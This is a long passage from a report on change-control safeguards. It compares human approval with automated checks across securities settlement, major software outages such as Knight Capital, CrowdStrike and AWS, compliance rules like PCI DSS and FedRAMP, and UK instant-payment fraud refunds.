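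The industry's answer to these problems is mostly to start earlier and automate more, but it does not want to keep shortening the cycle indefinitely. The American review concluded that same-day settlement was "not simply the next step" because it could introduce significant risks and complexities, and would need an independent study first.

### No return to a longer cycle

The SEC has shortened the US settlement cycle three times since 1993 and has not reversed any of the cuts. This record covers only one country, and a market elsewhere may have gone back to a longer cycle after a failure. It is also weak evidence for the one-way view, because T+1 has not produced a clear rise in fails and US regulators have therefore had little reason to reconsider it.

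Having people affirm every trade again would be expensive. DTCC's US confirmation service handled an average of 3.02 million confirmations a day in April 2026. At the earlier rate of 140 checks per clerk per day, reading them all would take about 21,600 clerks. Restoring human affirmation for only a narrow class of trades would be much easier. The SEC's rule already lets the parties to an unusual trade agree on more time, and the handbook's suggested wording for European exchanges does the same.

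Of the five possible outcomes after a failure, the EU's response best matches a substitute control. Trades there already fail under T+2, and the Commission has responded with machine-readable messages, automatic partial settlement and closer monitoring. From July 2027, the participants with the most significant fails must tell their depository every month why their trades failed and what they are doing about it. None of these measures requires a second person to approve a trade.

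Settlement is also better suited to automated substitutes for human approval than most kinds of payment are. The volume is enormous, both sides keep a record of the trade, and the usual problem is mismatched records rather than fraud. Software can detect a mismatch before any shares move. When a bank sends a customer's money to a fraudster, it often has no second record to compare, because the customer did order the payment.

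## Software outages: staged rollouts instead of restored sign-off

A broker, a phone network and several technology companies had seven large outages between 2012 and 2026. In response, the companies and their regulators mostly chose automatic safeguards, though two of the companies also added human approval for some kinds of change. Some of the outages happened because a change bypassed one of the main safeguards, the staged rollout.

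### How a staged rollout works

The company first chooses a small group of machines to receive the change. The group should resemble the rest, since a company that tries an update only on its own new laptops will not learn what it does to a customer's old server. The group must also be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, the chance that the group includes a machine that crashes is about 1 percent for a group of 100 and about 95 percent for a group of 30,000.

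Next, software monitors the group, for example by counting crashes and errors. A crashed machine may send no error report, so the software must also detect machines that stop reporting. It should monitor the first group separately. The number of computers connected to the security company CrowdStrike normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so a fault that crashed an entire first group of 1 percent could go unnoticed in the total.

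The company then waits before giving the change to a larger group. If the measurements cross a set threshold during the wait, the software automatically stops the rollout and restores the previous version. A low threshold catches more faults but also stops good updates when a few machines crash for unrelated reasons.

Suppose an update crashes every computer that receives it, and the company notices after 30 minutes. If it sends the update to 10 million computers at once, all of them crash. If it sends the update to 1 percent first and waits an hour, 100,000 crash. At 15 minutes per computer, repairing them by hand would take 25,000 hours of work instead of 2.5 million. But if the company waits only 15 minutes before widening the rollout to 10 percent, a million computers crash before it notices.

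An approver who caught half of these fatal faults would reduce the average damage from 10 million crashes per faulty update to five million. To do as well as the 1 percent stage, the approver would have to catch 99 percent of the faults. Adding the approver to the staged rollout would prevent only another 50,000 crashes per faulty update on average, and would delay every good update too. This comparison favours the staged rollout because the fault appears quickly and the first group's crashes do not spread.

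### A missed server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in one morning despite a staged rollout. In late July 2012, it began installing new code, a few servers at a time, on the system that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

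The missed server still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that told this code to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, and did not retest the code. The new software reused the setting that had once turned the old code on. On 1 August, orders with this setting began to arrive for a new trading programme. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth they turned on the old code, which kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost roughly $10 million a minute.

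The staged rollout did not reveal the problem, apparently because no orders used the setting until the programme began. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails about an error involving the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Engineers then rolled back the change, which is safe only if the previous version is safe. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made matters worse by activating the old code on those servers too.

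The SEC found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the losses. This is good evidence for a second check, but a person did not need to do it. A program could have compared the code on the eight servers and found the difference in seconds.

The SEC brought the case under its Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, such as duplicates, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Under the rule, people approve the limits and software applies them to each order.

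Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts. The human sign-off had not helped either. In March 2012 the chief executive had signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing the error in the wording.

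Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released code, how it responded to incidents and whether its capital limits stopped orders automatically. The SEC did not directly order Knight to have a second technician check each installation. It considered improvements Knight had already made but did not list them, so it is unclear whether Knight introduced that check.

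### A lowered risk rating at Rogers

Early on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, deleted a filter from the settings of some of its routers while tidying up the configuration. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed to the core of the network. Without it, they flooded the core routers, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost phone or internet service, and full service took about 26 hours to return. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report published by Canada's telecoms regulator, describes how the change went through without scrutiny.

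The change was the sixth of seven phases in a network upgrade. Rogers first rated the upgrade high-risk, but its risk algorithm had lowered the rating to "Low" by the sixth phase because it took account of earlier successes. Under Rogers's procedure, a low-rated change needed neither higher approval nor a laboratory test, whereas Swedbank employees had skipped the approval their procedure required.

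Earlier successes were weak evidence that this phase was safe. Even if every phase had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the first five would all succeed 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). The phases also involved different changes, so success in one was little reason to expect success in the next. Xona said that a change to this kind of filter should always count as high-risk.

A staged rollout might not have helped much, because deleting the filter from even one router could have flooded the core that the whole network depended on. Starting with a small group limits the damage only if a failure stays within that group. An overload limit on the core routers would have been a better automatic safeguard, but Rogers had not configured one.

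Recovery was slow because Rogers' engineers relied on the failed network to reach the routers and talk to one another. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, and its engineers at first suspected the wrong one, which is consistent with the argument against large batches.

Rogers then added overload protection, built a separate network for managing its equipment, and replaced the risk algorithm. Xona found that the new algorithm would have rated the change that caused the outage as high-risk and required a stricter audit and approval by senior technical staff. Rogers therefore restored approval for a narrow class of changes, alongside several substitute controls.

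### Configuration changes that bypassed the stages

Companies often test their software carefully and release it in stages, but send out the data that controls it much faster. CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside Windows, uses frequently updated files that describe suspicious behaviour. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

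CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, although the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests missed this because they always allowed any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. The new file specified a value for that field, so the program looked for a twenty-first value, read beyond the end of its data and crashed the computer.

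An approver who read the file would probably have found nothing wrong, because it had the 21 fields that the official definition required. CrowdStrike's automatic validator passed it for the same reason. Testing the file on a few computers would have revealed the fault almost at once. But CrowdStrike released it without a staged rollout, relying on its earlier tests, the validator and several previous releases that had worked, according to its preliminary review (CrowdStrike, 2024, press release). Like Rogers, CrowdStrike treated the success of earlier changes as evidence that a different change was safe.

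CrowdStrike now uses staged rollouts for these files too. It also corrected the mismatch, added tests and made the program check how many values it has before reading them. The company did not report adding a human approval step of its own, but customers can now choose when and where to install these files. A customer could therefore have its own staff approve each file first, although they would know less about it than CrowdStrike does.

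Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier it had added a feature to Service Control, which checks whether customers' requests comply with usage limits and other policies. Google released the code region by region, according to the copy of its incident report posted by Ventrata. But the faulty part ran only when triggered by a particular kind of policy change, so the rollout never tested it.

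The policy change contained blank fields that the new code could not handle. It spread around the world "within seconds", in Google's words as quoted by Willison (2025), and Service Control began crashing in every region. Google wanted the policy data to match everywhere because the usage limits apply globally, so the data was copied quickly to all regions instead of going first to one, where the fault could have shown up before it reached the others.

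Google said that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. It normally uses these flags to turn on a feature for its own internal projects first and then region by region, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. An approver could have noticed the blank fields, but would also have had to know that they were dangerous.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty part everywhere within 40, using a switch they had built in as a precaution. The largest regions took longer to recover because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded other systems. One region in the central United States took almost three hours. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* shows that one customer was still warning its users of disruptions after the other regions had recovered.

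CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* reports that Google planned to isolate Service Control's functions from one another and make them "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. While the check is broken, though, nothing enforces its policy. Google could accept this for a usage limit more easily than a bank could for a fraud check.

### Automation switched off at AWS

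The AWS outage of October 2025 began in software that was already running, not in a new release. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, uses one program to plan which machines its web address should point to and three copies of another program to apply those plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a newer plan with an old one. It had checked that its plan was current when it started, but did not check again before applying it. A second copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the address pointing to no machines.

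The software could not repair the error, so engineers fixed it by hand. The address worked again after about two and a half hours, but the failure had spread to other services, and the disruption in AWS's Northern Virginia region lasted more than 14 hours.

Having a person approve each plan would have been a poor safeguard. The database has hundreds of thousands of address records that need frequent updates, and each plan was presumably fine when the software made it. The error was in the order in which the copies applied and deleted the plans.

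AWS turned off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protections before turning them back on. Of the companies, AWS came closest to taking a whole process away from software. It did not explain how it would update the records in the meantime, so it is unclear how much of the work passed to people.

During the outage, engineers had also switched off a system that removes failing machines from service, because misleading health checks were making it remove healthy ones. They turned it back on less than five hours later. AWS's longer-term remedy was to automatically limit how much capacity the system can remove.

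### Slow faults and urgent updates

A larger first group helps detect rare faults but not slow ones. If a fault crashes a machine once every hundred years on average, 100,000 machines will probably show two or three crashes in a day. But if a program gradually uses up memory and crashes each machine on its tenth day, a five-day rollout will reach all of them before the first one fails. The company could watch memory use, which would show the problem sooner, or leave some machines on the old version as a reserve.

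Other faults stay dormant until something triggers them. That took two weeks for the Google fault, about five months for the CrowdStrike fault and seven years for the Knight fault. A company can't wait that long after every change, but it can deliberately trigger the new code during the rollout, as CrowdStrike now does in testing by requiring a specific value in each field.

Staging the rollout of an urgent security update leaves the computers still waiting for it exposed to attack. Suppose attackers break into one in 10,000 unprotected computers every hour, and an update that stops them has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault that crashes every computer that receives it. Sending it to 10 million computers at once causes an average of 10,000 crashes. Sending it to 1 percent first and waiting an hour reduces the average to 100, provided the fault shows within the hour. During that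 hour, attackers break into about 990 of the computers still waiting.

That is a good trade-off if a break-in is about as harmful as a crash. A 24-hour wait would be a bad one because it would let attackers into nearly 24,000 computers. CrowdStrike issues its files to respond quickly to new threats, so its customers face this trade-off whenever they delay a file. Even in an emergency, a short first stage makes sense unless the attack is spreading much faster, or the update is much less likely to fail, than in this example.

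### Two Google outages in 2026

In August 2026, routine work on fibre-optic cables in Oregon unexpectedly reduced the capacity between Google's data centres there. Software failed to reroute the traffic properly, and many services slowed down or failed for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In its incident report, Google Cloud (2026) promised better automatic rerouting, as well as stricter safety checks and more spare circuits before routine maintenance, but did not mention any new human approval.

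Google responded differently to an outage in London that October. A cable fault cut power to a data centre while one of its two main supply lines was disconnected for repairs. The controller for the emergency generators detected voltage on the disconnected line and did not start them. The batteries ran out within minutes, and services in the region were disrupted for just over six hours. According to a second report by Google Cloud (2026), the backup controller ran the same logic and used the same sensors, so it made the same mistake.

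Google corrected and tested the controller, froze planned maintenance at similar sites and introduced "elevated approvals and reviews" for configuration changes outside its standard designs. It also plans to have a second team verify that the controllers' code has been properly reviewed after a new site opens. People carry out these approvals and checks, but Google also added tests of the generators under full load. Approval is easier to justify here than for ordinary software because these configuration changes are presumably rare and a mistake can stay hidden until the power fails.

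### What the companies added and delivered

| Outage | Main automatic or technical remedy | Human approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Review of whether capital limits stop orders automatically | Unclear whether Knight added the double-check |
| Rogers, 2022 | Overload protection and a new risk algorithm | Yes, for high-risk changes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Staged rollout and more tests | None reported at CrowdStrike, but customers can control installation |
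| Google, June 2025 | Isolation of functions, with checks that fail open | None reported |
| AWS, 2025 | Automation off until fixed, and limits on removing capacity | Unclear how much work passed to people |
| Google, August 2026 | Stricter safety checks and better rerouting | None reported |
| Google, October 2026 | Corrected controllers and generator tests | Yes, for non-standard configuration changes |

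No company reported requiring a person to approve every change. Rogers and Google's data-centre staff added approval where one change could disable shared equipment and releasing it to a small group first would offer little protection. This fits the expectation that approvals return for rare actions that are hard to undo, even though no attacker was involved. But seven well-known outages cannot show how companies usually respond, and most of the evidence comes from companies that want to reassure their customers.

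CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), published 18 days after the crash, lists the new deployment stages as complete. This is the company's own statement, though it had also hired two outside firms to review its code. Google marked the new approvals in its data centres as complete on 30 October 2026, but when it last updated the report, in early November, it still had tests and code reviews to finish by December.

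AWS's promise is harder to check. AWS commits to publishing a summary of each major outage with its causes and the actions taken, but this does not require it to announce when a temporary measure ends. It is therefore unclear how long the DynamoDB automation stayed off.

Rogers received the most outside scrutiny. The CRTC wrote in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had confirmed "the implementation of all measures". But Xona's full report, published four months later, still described a C$261 million project to separate the wireless and wired networks as unfinished. The report was also inconsistent about automatic rollback, listing it as working on the core routers in one place and "under investigation" in another. Xona was satisfied with the improvements overall, but cautioned that the new risk algorithm was complex and that only experience would show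 how well it worked.

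## Sarbanes-Oxley, PCI DSS and continuous deployment

Companies that publish accounts or take card payments must satisfy auditors that nobody can change important software unchecked. The rules largely allow continuous deployment. Most of them require a second party and a written record and let the firm decide how to provide them, although the payment-card standard can require three people for a single change. Many software teams assume that continuous deployment is ruled out because a board or a manager has to sign off every release. IT Revolution's *An Unlikely Union* (2015) calls this a misconception, though IT Revolution sells books about fast software delivery and so has an interest in saying so.

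### What auditors made of Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of a US-listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also examine those controls. The figures in a company's accounts come from software, so a person who can change that software unnoticed can falsify the accounts. Auditors therefore ask who can change financial systems and how the company would detect a change, although Section 404 does not mention software releases or change advisory boards.

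Auditors test the controls that the company has chosen. If its policy requires a board to approve every change, they look for the board's approvals. If its policy requires a colleague to review every change and software to block any unreviewed change, they can test that instead. A company may therefore believe that the law requires board approval when only its own policy does.

The internal auditors of Nationwide, a US insurer, described their tests at a 2021 conference, according to IT Revolution (2022). They check that someone other than the developer tested each change before it went live, and they look for recorded approvals in a sample of 1 to 30 changes. If software releases the changes, they examine its settings to see whether it would reject a change that had skipped a required check, and then observe whether it actually rejects one.

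### Code review and approval under PCI DSS

PCI DSS is a security standard that the card industry imposes on businesses that handle card data. Version 4.0.1, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), requires firms to review their own software for security flaws before release. The review can be manual, automated or both, and an automated review needs no human reviewer. Manual reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author", and management must also approve the change. "Management" includes anyone whom the firm has formally made accountable for releases and who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review involves three people (the author, a reviewer and an approver).

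A separate requirement covers every change to live systems and calls for "documented change approval by authorized parties". The Council's guidance says that people with suitable authority and knowledge should give this approval, but does not specify whether they may approve a whole class of changes in advance. It explicitly allows a firm to authorise the scripts that run on payment pages through an automated workflow, and to confirm the authorisation afterwards if doing so beforehand is impractical. A firm that wants to release other code without a person approving each change should first settle with its assessor whether advance approval is acceptable.

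The standard also requires firms to separate roles between live and test systems so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". A firm with few staff, where one person does several jobs, can use other controls, such as limiting a developer's access to the live systems.

Little of this is new. Cloudaware's *6.4.5.2 Documented change approval by authorized parties* reproduces the approval requirement from version 3.2.1, and the wording has not changed. Version 3.2.1 also required "separation of duties between development/test and production environments" (quoted in Sikich's *How to Meet DevOps PCI DSS Requirements*). Version 4.0 replaced that phrase with the separation of "roles and functions" and stated the purpose of the separation. It also split the code-review requirement in two, making clear that an independent reviewer and management approval are required only for manual reviews.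 The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v.4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022) classes both edits as clarifications, so they are weak evidence that the Council meant to relax the requirements. Version 4.0.1 neither added nor deleted requirements, according to the Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

The Council requires more automation in monitoring. Until March 2025, a firm could protect a public website by having specialists assess it once a year and after significant changes. Now it must run software that continually detects and prevents attacks. Firms must also use automated tools to review their security logs.

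### A compliant pipeline, step by step

IT Revolution's *DevOps Audit Defense Toolkit* draws on organisations that release software frequently under compliance rules. It describes the controls of a fictional company, which O'Reilly's *Compliance as code* summarises. Suppose that a developer at an online shop wants to change how it calculates card refunds. A process that combines the toolkit's controls with those of PCI DSS could work like this:

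1. The developer opens a ticket that explains the change, and edits a copy of the code. The main version is protected, so the system refuses any change that has not passed review and testing.
2. A colleague reads the change and approves it. Refunds are sensitive, so a security specialist reads it too. Someone accountable for releases, who has neither written nor reviewed the code, then gives the management approval.
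3. Software scans the code for common security mistakes, runs the tests and records the results in the ticket. A serious problem stops the change.
4. A program installs the change on the live servers, using an account that no developer controls. Developers can look at the live systems to diagnose faults but cannot alter them.
5. If the pipeline itself breaks, an engineer can get temporary access to the live servers. The system logs what the engineer does and then withdraws the access. IT managers read the access logs every week, and another program looks for changes that did not come through the pipeline.
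6. The auditor picks some changes on the live systems and traces each one back to its ticket, approvals and test results. Starting from the tickets would miss any change that never had one.

At Swedbank, staff could change a critical system without going to the board. Here they would need an account they do not have.

Under the toolkit, even urgent repairs should go through the pipeline, and emergency access is easy to abuse. IT Revolution (2024) excerpts a novel by software practitioners in which a security director complains that most "emergency" access is not for emergencies and that nobody tracks or revokes it. He suggests a score that adds ten points for each use of a permanent account on the live systems, five for emergency access that allows changes, and one for read-only emergency access. A real firm could use this score to see whether its emergency route had become the normal one.

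Most releases under the toolkit are standard changes, which management has approved in advance as a class. The board does not consider each one, but a colleague still reviews it, as DORA also recommends. Larger features are deployed switched off, and development, operations and compliance staff coordinate before anyone turns them on. The board can then spend its time on changes to the policies themselves. The definition of a standard change matters a great deal. Rogers had its outage after an algorithm rated a dangerous change as low-risk.

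Sampling is a weak test of such a process when violations are rare. If 1 percent of changes skipped review, a random sample of 30 has only about a 26 percent chance of including one of them (1 − 0.99^30). If 10 percent skipped it, the chance is about 96 percent. Auditors can instead use a pipeline's records to check every change, as Nationwide's auditors have begun to do. The PCI Security Standards Council tells assessors to review everything if automated tools can do so quickly and effectively.

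Checking everything does not show whether reviewers read the code. For example, a table of evidence that accompanies the same novel (IT Revolution, 2022) measures peer review by the "number of approvers". To address this, the toolkit recommends that managers check some of the reviews themselves.

### Etsy's separate card systems

Etsy, an online marketplace, had to comply with PCI DSS once its payments reached a volume set by its financial institution. According to Oates in *Crafting a PCI Solution*, Etsy's existing systems and open culture made the usual controls impractical to add, so the company designed a new payment system. The project went from concept to a passed audit in less than three months.

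Continuous Delivery's *PCI-DSS and continuous deployment at Etsy* (2012) summarises an interview with Michael Rembetsy, who ran Etsy's operations engineering. The company was releasing software 25 to 50 times a day. Rembetsy described its card systems as "a whole separate Etsy, essentially". In those systems, developers had no access to the live database, every change needed a ticket, and Etsy created separate roles for sending changes to testing and to production. Developers could still read the live logs and ask the database administrators who worked alongside them for help. A change could go live in under an hour through the normal process.

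Etsy apparently kept a person in charge of each release to the card systems, so this was not continuous deployment in the strict sense. It still shows that releases can take less than a week with segregation of duties. To release that quickly, Etsy had to build a second set of systems and hire more people to fill the separate roles. The main benefit of isolating the card systems was that the stricter rules did not apply to the rest of the site. Etsy later moved its card systems out of a physical data centre, which made audits easier, and its first piece of advice from that project was to avoid PCI work "unless you have to", according to Adyen, a payments company.

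Wirth and Smith, in *GOV.UK Pay gets Payment Card Industry (PCI) accreditation*, report that the British government's payment service complied with the standard while using continuous delivery. The Etsy and GOV.UK Pay accounts both come from the organisations themselves, and neither compares failures before and after.

### FedRAMP: notice instead of permission

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has removed an outside approval from its rules. The National Law Review explains that a provider previously had to ask an agency official to approve a significant change, and the agency could suspend or revoke the authorisation of a provider that did not ask. FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* proposed that authorisation should already include permission to make most changes.

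FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the resulting rules. Providers could adopt them from July 2026, and they become mandatory for existing certifications in January 2027, with a grace period.

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and bug fixes | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
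| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre | At least 30 and again 10 business days before starting, then within 5 after finishing and within 5 after verification |

Someone at the provider still approves these changes, because each notice must include the approver's name and title. In an emergency, the provider can make any change first and send the notices later.

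The provider also classifies its own changes, which creates a temptation to call a transformative change adaptive. It can then send a notice two weeks after the work is done instead of giving six weeks' warning. As a safeguard, FedRAMP requires providers to keep records of how they classified each change and produce them on request.

FedRAMP can restore prior approval for a provider as a condition of a formal corrective action plan. This would cover a narrow class, which FedRAMP would choose by the provider's record rather than by the type of change, so one provider's failure does not slow down the others.

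### The EU's rules for financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and other financial firms, requires approval for every change to software, hardware or security settings. Its detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, require firms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. In an emergency, firms can approve the change afterwards.

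If "functions" means departments, a colleague on the same team cannot approve a change, and banks will need something like a change advisory board. If it means people's roles in a particular change, a colleague who neither requested nor installed the change can approve it, and the pipeline described above could comply. The article does not specify which meaning applies, so a bank should ask its supervisor before it abolishes its board. The article also does not explicitly require the approver to be a person, but a bank would be rash to rely on that.

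According to another article, firms should prevent anyone from holding a combination of access rights that they could use to bypass controls. The people who run pipelines may hold such a combination.

### Where the pipeline can fail

Two developers who always approve each other's changes satisfy a rule that requires a reviewer other than the author. They may be colluding or just doing each other a favour by not reading closely. When code is reviewed manually, PCI DSS makes this harder by requiring a third person to approve the release, though that person may only confirm that a review took place.

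The toolkit assigns reviewers at random where possible. In a team of ten, a dishonest developer with one accomplice has a one-in-nine chance of getting that accomplice as the reviewer. But if the developer can withdraw the request and try again, the chance rises to about 45 percent over five attempts. The system should therefore keep the first reviewer when someone resubmits a change, or at least record the withdrawals. Managers can also count how often each pair of developers approves each other's work.

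Administrators are a more serious problem. Someone who controls the pipeline's settings could turn off the review requirement, release a change and turn the requirement back on a minute later. An auditor who examined the settings the day before would have found nothing wrong. A firm can reduce the risk by putting the settings under the same review as the code and giving control of the repository and the deployment account to different people. It should also keep the logs where neither person can edit them. Somebody will always be able to override the system, but with these measures it takes at least two people to do so unnoticed.

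When a developer asks an AI to write the refund change and then reviews it, it is unclear who the author is. If the AI is the author, the developer counts as someone else and may review the code. PCI DSS's code-review requirements do not address this case. The safer reading is that whoever instructed the AI is the author, so another person has to do the review. Auditors have faced similar uncertainty before. The audit firm Schellman wrote in *Devops Audit Developers With Access To Production* (2012) that the traditional separation of duties was becoming "more and more gray".

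An AI could also do the reviewing. PCI DSS allows automated reviews, and Nationwide's auditors already speak of dividing duties between a developer and a "digital worker", meaning a script that checks and releases code. But an auditor can read a script's rules and predict what it will reject. A language model is harder to test that way, and if the same model wrote the code, it is likely to overlook its own mistakes. In the earlier calculation with two checkers, if each misses 20 percent of errors and 90 percent of those misses have a common cause, about 18 percent get past both. The second check would then catch very few of the errors the first one missed, but the pipeline would still record it as a pass.

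A firm could give the auditor better evidence by testing the AI reviewer with planted faults, just as it could test human approvers. It could also keep a human reviewer, but the Council's guidance warns that code review is tiring and works best in small amounts, and AI would soon write more code than a person could review well.

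## Instant payments: delays and checks added after fraud

Customers who send instant payments to fraudsters rarely get the money back from them. The UK's Faster Payments System moves money between accounts almost in real time, so a fraudster can pass it on before the victim suspects anything. New refund rules began in October 2024, and in their first year sending banks recovered 16 percent of the money in claims that qualified for a refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. Citibank recovered a far larger share of its mistaken Revlon transfer by asking for it back, but it had paid known lenders.

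In push-payment fraud, a fraudster deceives the victim into sending the payment. A bank's usual safeguards check whether an order comes from the customer, so the payment passes. A slower payment would give the customer time to mention it to a relative, and the bank time to notice, for example, that a pensioner is sending £20,000 to an account opened last week.

British victims lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19 percent more than in 2024, according to industry figures reported by Payment Expert (2026). Losses from payments customers had not authorised, mostly card fraud, fell 5 percent to £703.4 million.

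The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about push-payment fraud in September 2016. Over the next eight years, the UK introduced a check on the payee's name, made banks refund most victims and gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments.

### Checking the payee's name

Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Before instant payments had this check, a customer could enter a plumber's name with a thief's account number and get no warning. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020. Extensions in 2023 and 2024 brought it to about 99 percent of Faster Payments transactions, according to Frontier Economics.

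The name check works best when a fraudster poses as somebody the victim already meant to pay. If a thief sends a forged invoice with new bank details, the name on the account will probably not match the supplier's. The check also catches typing errors.

The name check does much less against someone who sells a car that does not exist. The victim enters the seller's name, the account is in that name, and the check reports a match. As with matched records in securities settlement, the match shows only that two pieces of information agree.

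### Refunds that banks must pay

From 2019, banks could sign a voluntary code that committed them to refund victims who had taken reasonable care. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost, and firms outside it refunded 17 percent, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The bank that received the stolen money generally refunded nothing, although it had given the fraudster an account.

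Refunds became mandatory on 7 October 2024, and the sending and receiving banks now each pay half. The sending bank must normally refund the victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse if the customer did not take enough care, for example if they ignored warnings. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

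The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and small charities. They do not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Transfers between two accounts at the same bank are also outside the scheme (Which?, 2026).

The 50 percent share changes how much each bank saves by checking a payment, which affects the earlier calculation of when a check is worth its cost. Suppose checking a risky payment prevents an average loss of £50. If the whole loss qualifies for a refund, the sending and receiving banks now each save £25 per check. Previously, the receiving bank saved nothing, and a sending bank that refunded 17 percent of losses saved £8.50. But a sending bank that already refunded 68 percent saved £34, so splitting refunds equally could weaken its reason to check outgoing payments.

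Banks' accounts to Frontier Economics broadly fit this. Firms outside the old code more often described large new investments, while members more often described improvements to existing controls. At one firm outside the code, the prospect of refunds led the chief executive to review its fraud controls, and the firm added new detection software and a way to hold risky payments. For members, the new liability had its clearest effect on incoming payments.

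### Whether fraud fell

Frontier Economics found that the value of push-payment fraud over Faster Payments was about 21 percent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000.

The industry's 19 percent increase is compatible with Frontier Economics' figure because the two count cases at different times. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counts a case when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of fake investments may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases in the 2025 total probably began before the refund rules took effect.

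To keep its comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. In 2023 these made up 80 percent of the total by value. The excluded 20 percent contains many of the slow investment frauds that drove the industry's increase, and nobody can yet tell whether losses from those have fallen.

The strongest evidence that the refund rules helped is that fraud fell much more at the firms that had received the most of it relative to their size. The five with the highest rates cut fraud by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut it by at most 23 percent, and some of those did not cut it at all. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next anyway, and some were catching up on controls they should already have had. Still, falls this large, at firms that say they acted because of the refunds, are hard to attribute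 to chance.

Refunds also rose, from 54 to 65 percent of the money lost. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure, 88 percent, or £316 million over 18 months, because it counts only losses that the scheme covers.

One fear was that people would become careless once they expected a refund. Banks rejected only about 3 percent of claims, by value, for lack of care, but this is weak evidence that people stayed careful, because banks said the exception for careless customers was hard to use. One firm applied it to more than a quarter of claims and others never did. A January 2025 survey is more reassuring. Only 24 percent of consumers knew the policy existed, so it could not have made the rest careless, though this protection will weaken as more people learn about the policy.

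### Fraud outside the rules

Fraudsters can respond to the rules by asking for payments the rules do not cover. Losses on international push payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in such frauds rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rules took effect.

The amount that moved because of the rules decides whether the policy has paid for itself so far. Frontier Economics' estimates, in millions of pounds a year, are:

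| Item | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud that victims reported quickly | +73 |
| Extra costs to banks of prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit from these two items** | **+17 to +29** |
| Fall in slowly reported fraud, if it matched the rest | +18 |
| Rise in international fraud, if the rules caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit from all four items** | **−4 to +8** |

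The last line is based on a worst-case assumption about international fraud and a fairly hopeful one about slow fraud. It is also based on the assumption that push-payment fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rules. Frontier Economics thinks it would have grown, in which case the benefit is larger. The table omits the distress that victims avoid, which would add to the benefit. It also omits any cryptocurrency losses that the rules caused and the harm to customers whose legitimate payments were held up, which would reduce it.

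UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds are not stopping fraud and calls for tougher duties on social media companies, where much of it starts. Banks would gain if those companies shared the cost of refunds, and the fall at the worst-affected firms suggests that refunds do prevent some fraud by giving banks a reason to act. But a bank sees the fraud only at the last step, after the victim has believed the advertisement and perhaps spent weeks talking to the fraudster.

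### The power to delay a payment

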